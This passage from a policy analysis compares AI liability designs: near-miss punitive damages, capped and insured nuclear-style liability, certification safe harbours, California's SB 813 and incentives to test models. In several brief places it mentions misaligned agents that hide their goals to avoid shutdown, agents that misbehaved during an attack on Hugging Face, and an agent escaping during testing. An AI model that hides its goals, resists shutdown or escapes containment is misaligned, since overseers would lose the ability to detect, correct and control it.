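The objection that bears most directly on alignment is that near-miss damages reward developers for preventing near misses, which is not the same as preventing catastrophes. Suppose, as before, that a model has a 10% chance of a revealing failure, which would bring a $20 billion award, and a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer can take two precautions:

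- Alignment research costs $200 million and halves both risks.
- Cosmetic training stops most of the small failures, cutting their chance from 10% to 1%, and does nothing about the catastrophe.

On its own, the research would save the developer $1 billion in expected punitive damages, while the cosmetic training would save it $1.8 billion. After the training, the research would save only another $100 million, which is less than the research costs. The developer would therefore skip the research, and the risk of catastrophe would not change.

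Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones, and that his plan works badly if near misses are unlikely, because developers and insurers would then ignore them. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but says other policies might be needed if they arose.

There is now at least some reason to expect AI catastrophes that no near misses precede. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests whether models deceive people, told the Senate hearing that capable but misaligned agents might hide their goals to avoid being shut down. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious damage would give no earlier warning. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, agents misbehaved visibly while the damage was still limited, but nobody can tell from one incident how often warnings will come first.

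In principle, a court could counter the cosmetic training by raising the award as near misses became rarer. If the chance of a near miss fell to 1%, an award of $200 billion would restore the expected payment to $2 billion, and the research would again be worth doing. But the court would have to know how many failures the developer had hidden, and few developers could pay such an award.

### Trout's proposal

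Cristian Trout's plan is closer to nuclear law. Developers of frontier models would carry strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow class of catastrophes, and a mutual insurer would cover them. Trout works for an AI insurer, which could benefit if the law required more insurance.

Exclusive liability, known as channelling in nuclear law, would make only the developer pay for a catastrophe. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would not have to cover the same catastrophe several times over, but deployers would have less reason to guard against the worst accidents. Limited liability would cap what the developer owes, making the risk small enough to insure. Ordinary liability law would still cover less serious accidents.

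A mutual insurer belongs to the companies it insures, so each developer would help to pay for the others' catastrophes. Suppose five developers each have a 0.2% chance a year of an accident that costs the mutual $50 billion. Expected losses are then $100 million a year for each developer and $500 million for the group. Research that halved everyone's risk would save the group $250 million a year, but a developer covering only its own losses would save just $50 million. If the research cost $80 million a year, it would be worth funding for the mutual but not for any developer alone. A mutual could therefore address the underinvestment Trout describes, in which developers spend too little on safety research because rivals share the benefit.

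The arrangement could also make members careless. If they shared all losses equally, each would bear only a fifth of the cost of its own accidents, so a member that halved its risk would save $10 million a year instead of $50 million. The mutual would have to charge risky members more or inspect them, as nuclear operators inspect one another. Insurers have a mixed record of doing this in cybersecurity, but companies that have to help pay for a rival's disaster have more reason than most to check its safety closely.

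Such a mutual might also need some protection from antitrust law, since competitors would be sharing information and setting conditions for one another. Weil, too, thinks antitrust exemptions may be justified to slow a race between developers. Hawley told the September hearing that he would not support an exemption, and accused the companies of wanting to write their own rules.

Weil objects to the nuclear model itself, because its cap on liability leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He thinks a cap can be sensible when regulators know how to make a technology safe, as they do with reactors. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so he wants developers and their insurers to carry the risk of the worst outcomes.

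### Which proposal works when a developer cannot pay?

The table compares the two plans using the same invented risk, a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A developer that took full account of this risk would count an expected loss of $2 billion. The table shows what two developers would actually count under each plan. For Trout's plan, it assumes a $50 billion cap and premiums that match each developer's risk. For Weil's, it assumes a 10% chance of a near miss, a $20 billion award and no insurance.

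| Rule | Developer worth $5 billion | Developer worth $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $10 million | $600 million |
| Trout's capped and insured liability | $100 million | $100 million |
| Strict liability with Weil's near-miss damages | $510 million | $2.6 billion |

Trout's plan would make the poorer developer account for ten times as much harm as strict liability alone would, because the premium reflects $50 billion of harm and the developer has only $5 billion to lose. The cap would make the richer developer account for only a sixth as much harm as it would if all its assets were at risk. A cap set well below what the largest developers own would therefore weaken their incentives. The asset thresholds for taking care under strict liability also exist because a developer can lose no more than it owns, so compulsory insurance helps most with the firms furthest below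 those thresholds.

Weil's near-miss damages work better with both developers. For the richer one they are more than necessary, since an award of $14 billion would have been enough. The poorer one could pay only $5 billion of the award, so it would still take into account just a quarter of the expected harm. If Weil's insurance requirement made the poorer developer carry $20 billion of cover that included punitive damages, the premium would have to be at least $2 billion. A company worth $5 billion would probably not release the model at that price, which would be the right decision unless the model's benefits were very large.

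These figures make Weil's plan look better than it is, because they assume that near misses happen, courts recognise them, and juries estimate the risk correctly. Insurance premiums are due every year whether or not there has been a warning, so for a model that hides its faults they are the sounder part of both plans, provided that insurers can judge the risk without an accident to learn from. An insurer that cannot may refuse to offer cover. Insurers have studied reactors for decades, yet an American nuclear site carries only $500 million in private insurance, a hundredth of the $50 billion in this example.

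Insurance also combines aims that are often treated as competing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) divides approaches to AI liability into deterrence, market-driven governance and quick relief for victims, and finds that the main difficulty is combining them. A solvent insurer could pay victims promptly and charge careless developers higher premiums. Near-miss damages would not compensate the victims of a catastrophe, because the developer would have paid that money to the victims of an earlier, smaller accident, if there had been one.

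Neither plan reaches every developer. An American court can order a foreign company to pay, but may be unable to collect if the company has no assets in the United States. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce one another's judgments, but he doubts that it is feasible. He also accepts that liability would be much less effective if a government took over AI development, and that even a strictly liable company may be unable to protect a model from another state's hackers. He would add regulation and direct government help with security to address the hacking risk.

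## Which design does most for testing before deployment?

Testing a model before release can change a developer's legal position in three ways. It can reveal a fault that costs less to fix than to pay for the harm it would cause, and it can help prove that the developer took care. But if the developer releases the model and someone is hurt, the test results can also show that the developer knew of the danger.

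Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden fault that would cause $150 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the fault, and a $15 million repair would then reduce the harm to $50 million. Without the test, the expected harm is $30 million. With it, the expected total cost of testing, repair and remaining harm is $14 million, so the test is well worth running.

The developer's own costs depend on the liability rule and on how courts treat the test. Assume that under a negligence rule, 30% of the victims of an untested model win their cases.

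| Rule | How courts treat the test | Victims who win after a test | Developer's cost without the test | Developer's cost with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Irrelevant | 100% | $30 million | $14 million |
| Negligence | Proof of care | 10% | $9 million | $5 million |
| Negligence | Irrelevant | 30% | $9 million | $7 million |
| Negligence | Evidence that the developer knew of the danger | 90% | $9 million | $13 million |

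In the last row, the developer prefers not to test. It would avoid the test whenever the record raised victims' chances of winning in court above 50%. Courts could counter this by treating the failure to test as careless. If more than 43% of the victims of an untested model won their cases, the developer would test even if the record later counted against it.

Strict liability weakens the motive to stay ignorant because the developer pays whether or not it knew of the fault. The motive returns if victims need the developer's records to prove causation. If 30% of victims could prove it without those records and 90% could with them, the developer would again face costs of $9 million without the test and $13 million with it, so it would skip the test.

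Economists have reached similar conclusions about strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise two 1992 papers, one by Steven Shavell and one by Louis Kaplow and Shavell. Both found that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn about their risks. Shavell found that the incentive under negligence depends on the details of the rule. Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can give firms too much reason to investigate, because a firm that meets the standard escapes liability.

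Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that, under either rule, insurance can discourage firms from investigating their risks. A firm that hasn't investigated can buy cover priced for the average firm, while one that investigates may learn that it is dangerous and have to pay more. A firm that dislikes uncertainty may therefore prefer to pay the average price and not investigate. This probably matters more for start-ups than for large developers, which can absorb a higher premium. But an insurer can refuse to cover an untested model.

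### What four legal devices reward

The development-risk defence encourages a developer to run known tests, because the defence fails if one of them would have found the defect. It gives the developer less reason to invent new tests. If a new test exposes a previously undiscoverable fault, the developer has to repair it or risk paying for harm it would not otherwise have been liable for. This matters more for AI than for most products, because AI developers do much of the research that determines which faults anyone can discover.

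A regulatory compliance defence rewards firms for running the tests on the regulator's list. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows how narrow such lists can be. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but need not test them for a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

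If compliance is a complete defence, a fixed list of required tests can discourage developers from running any others. Suppose the $1 million test in the example is on the list, and a second test at the same price would find another fault just as likely and as harmful. A strictly liable developer would save $16 million by running the second test. A developer with a complete defence would save nothing, so it would run only the listed tests. The AI LEAD Act would avoid this problem by letting compliance help a developer's case without deciding it.

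Duties to disclose test records can discourage testing. Suppose customers would pay $20 for a harmless product, but the product's expected harm is equally likely to be $2 or $10. Customers who know only the average will pay $14 for an untested product. If the seller may keep bad results secret, it can charge $18 after a good result and about $14 after a bad one, so testing raises its average price by about $2. If it must publish every result, it can charge only $10 after a bad one, so testing doesn't raise its average price.

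Polinsky and Shavell prove a more general version, in which customers grow suspicious of sellers who stay silent. Mandatory disclosure makes testing less valuable to firms when there is no liability. It does the same under negligence, because customers bear the harm if the firm has met the standard of care. Under strict liability, customers expect full compensation, so test results do not affect what they will pay and the disclosure rule makes no difference. The model concerns harm to customers, so little of it applies to pedestrians or the targets of AI agents.

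Disclosure works better with a duty to test, because developers then can't skip tests to avoid finding bad results. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* recommends adding narrow procedural duties, such as thorough documentation, to existing law. These would help victims prove their cases, but developers who had to document only the tests they chose to run could still run fewer.

Courts could also rely less on the developer's files. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the care taken in building it. A developer that had avoided testing could still lose if an expert examined the model after an accident and found that it lacked basic safeguards. This would work best if the law required developers to keep a copy of each version they released.

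### Certification in exchange for protection

The fourth device is a safe harbour for developers that pass an outside assessment. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a detailed version, in which a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models.

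The protection has limits. A developer would lose it for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The developer would also remain liable for harm from its own internal use of a model, such as an agent that escapes during a test. A patient who received a wrong dose during ordinary use of a model could still sue. The parties would probably dispute what counts as misuse, especially if developers wrote broad prohibitions into their terms of service.

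Ball argues that general-purpose AI resembles electricity or the telephone network. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks no firm could pay for everything people do with AI. He also objects that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order accident cases reached them. Private bodies could write standards before an accident, and competition might lead them to find cheaper and better ways to test.

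Competition could also lead certifying bodies to be lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove protection from every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax body, since they could lose their own protection after a rival's accident. But the threat is less credible if one body certifies most of the industry, because revoking its licence would remove protection from careful and careless developers alike.

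Developers also have the least incentive to join where existing liability gives them the least reason to prevent misuse. Suppose certification costs $5 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $2 million a year in liability for misuse would stay out. One that expects to pay $20 million would join, but it already had a strong reason to prevent misuse. The scheme would increase its testing only if the private body required more than the developer would have done anyway to avoid lawsuits.

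Ball suggests softer versions that would keep more of that threat. The immunity could apply only below some level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Certification could also create a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could rebut, though Ball expects some developers would then decline to join.

California considered a broader bargain in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. The March 2025 version would have made certification a defence to claims for injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the defence would have protected the developer, deployers and users even if they had been negligent.

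The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer. Deployers would have been better off not investigating a certified system, because their findings might show that any harm was intentional. The staff also predicted "check-the-box" safety work and certifiers that competed by lowering their standards. Fathom hoped to become a certifier.

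McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The bill then stalled in committee in May 2025. It returned in 2026 without the presumption, as the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The Assembly passed the revised bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and it became law on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no safe harbour. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge the developers they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

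The law therefore avoids the main objections to the original bill, but it offers little reward for an audit. The Consumer Attorneys of California had pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good standards. A developer considering an audit must still guess whether a court will treat it as proof of care or as proof that the developer knew of a danger.

Legislatures can instead require audits without changing liability rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a bill passed by the Illinois legislature in 2026 that would require yearly outside audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The Great American AI Act draft would require checks by licensed organisations twice a year. Developers could not avoid either requirement by declining liability protection. Auditors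 would mainly check whether developers had complied with the law and their own safety plans, so the audits' value would depend on how much testing those plans included.

### Who can set a good test?

Sector regulators know how people use a product. A medical regulator can ask whether tired nurses notice a wrong dose, and a transport regulator can ask how a car behaves in heavy rain. But most of their tests come after a developer has sold its model to a hospital supplier or carmaker, and only the developer can test the model before it reaches any sector.

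Ball lists tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, researching alignment and control, and making the model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. No medical or transport regulator would naturally be responsible for any of these. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed requiring qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. These risks don't belong to a single sector either.

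A general AI body would know less than sector regulators about the fields that use AI. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have enough expertise in health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Chamber represents businesses that would have faced the standards, but its objection is sound for tests of skills such as dosing accuracy. It is weaker for tests of whether a model deceives its users or escapes from a closed environment, because those require expertise in AI itself.

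General tests also go out of date quickly. Ball says developers now change their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version may soon describe a model nobody uses. He would assess the whole firm, including its research practices and the models it uses internally. The 2025 amendments to SB 813 instead provided for certifying particular models and applications. That gives a hospital clearer information about what it is buying, but each significant update needs a new assessment.

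A sensible division would have the developer test the model's general behaviour and the firm that adapts the model test it in its field. Liability can support this division if each firm pays for harm that its tests could have prevented. A safe harbour for the developer based only on medical validation would reward it for testing that the adapting firm should do, rather than for testing general behaviour.

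### Comparing five designs

Ordinary negligence law is assumed to remain available under every design in the table. The combined design has a defect rule for all products, with standards and insurance for particular fields. It also has strict liability and compulsory insurance for catastrophes and attacks by AI agents, both of which apply from the start of testing. A dagger (†) marks judgements that rest on theory alone, without measurements of how firms or people responded to liability.

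| Design | Testing before release | Testing in the field of use | Harm caused during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence alone | Weak†: courts see only some tests, and records can count against the developer | Moderate: deployers must take care, and drivers took less care when their liability fell | Weak†: the victim must prove that containment was careless |
| Horizontal defect rule | Moderate: it covers many fields, and manufacturers with more liability did more research, up to a point | Moderate†: makers of finished products gain by checking the models inside them | Weak†: models not yet released usually fall outside the rule |
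| Horizontal strict liability for high-risk AI | Strong for listed uses, weak for others†: ignorance is no defence, but the list leaves gaps | Strong for listed uses†: both provider and deployer can have to pay | Weak†: a general-purpose model under test may have no listed use |
| Sector rules with insurance | Weak to moderate: the developer gains only if costs pass back to it, as they seem to have done from doctors to device makers | Strong where insurers can judge risk: they have sometimes audited customers and enforced safety codes | Weak†: car laws can cover road tests, but no field covers an escaped agent |
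| General rule with sector and catastrophe additions | Strong†: the developer pays for harm across fields, and insurers can demand tests for the worst risks | Strong†: sector standards say what adequate validation means | Strong†: liability for agents and catastrophes begins before release |

The unmarked judgements rest on indirect evidence from studies of drivers, manufacturers, doctors and insurers. None of these studies measured testing by AI developers. The research finding came from American product liability in general, so it shows only that a broad rule can encourage research, not that it does so better than several narrow ones.

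Strict liability for high-risk AI could give a maker of medical software a stronger reason to test than the combined design does, because the combined design would usually require proof of a defect. The combined design does better for a general-purpose model with many uses that are not on the high-risk list. Its advantage therefore depends on how much of a model's harm would fall outside that list.

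The last column matters because tests can cause accidents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Suppose the $1 million test in the earlier example also has a 1% chance of causing $300 million of harm, which adds $3 million to its expected cost. A developer that was strictly liable both during testing and after release would still run the test, because its expected costs would be $17 million with the test and $30 million without it. If it were strictly liable only during testing, and faced negligence claims after release in courts that ignored test records, it would skip the test, because its expected costs would be $10 million with the test and $9 million without it.

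Ball's scheme has a similar imbalance, since a certified developer would remain liable for accidents during internal tests but not for misuse after release. Compulsory tests could correct this if the private bodies chose the right ones. The combined design relies less on these bodies because its strict rules apply both during internal tests and after release. It would still be vulnerable if a sector law gave developers a complete defence for passing a short list of tests, since they would lose the incentive the general rule gives them to find other problems.
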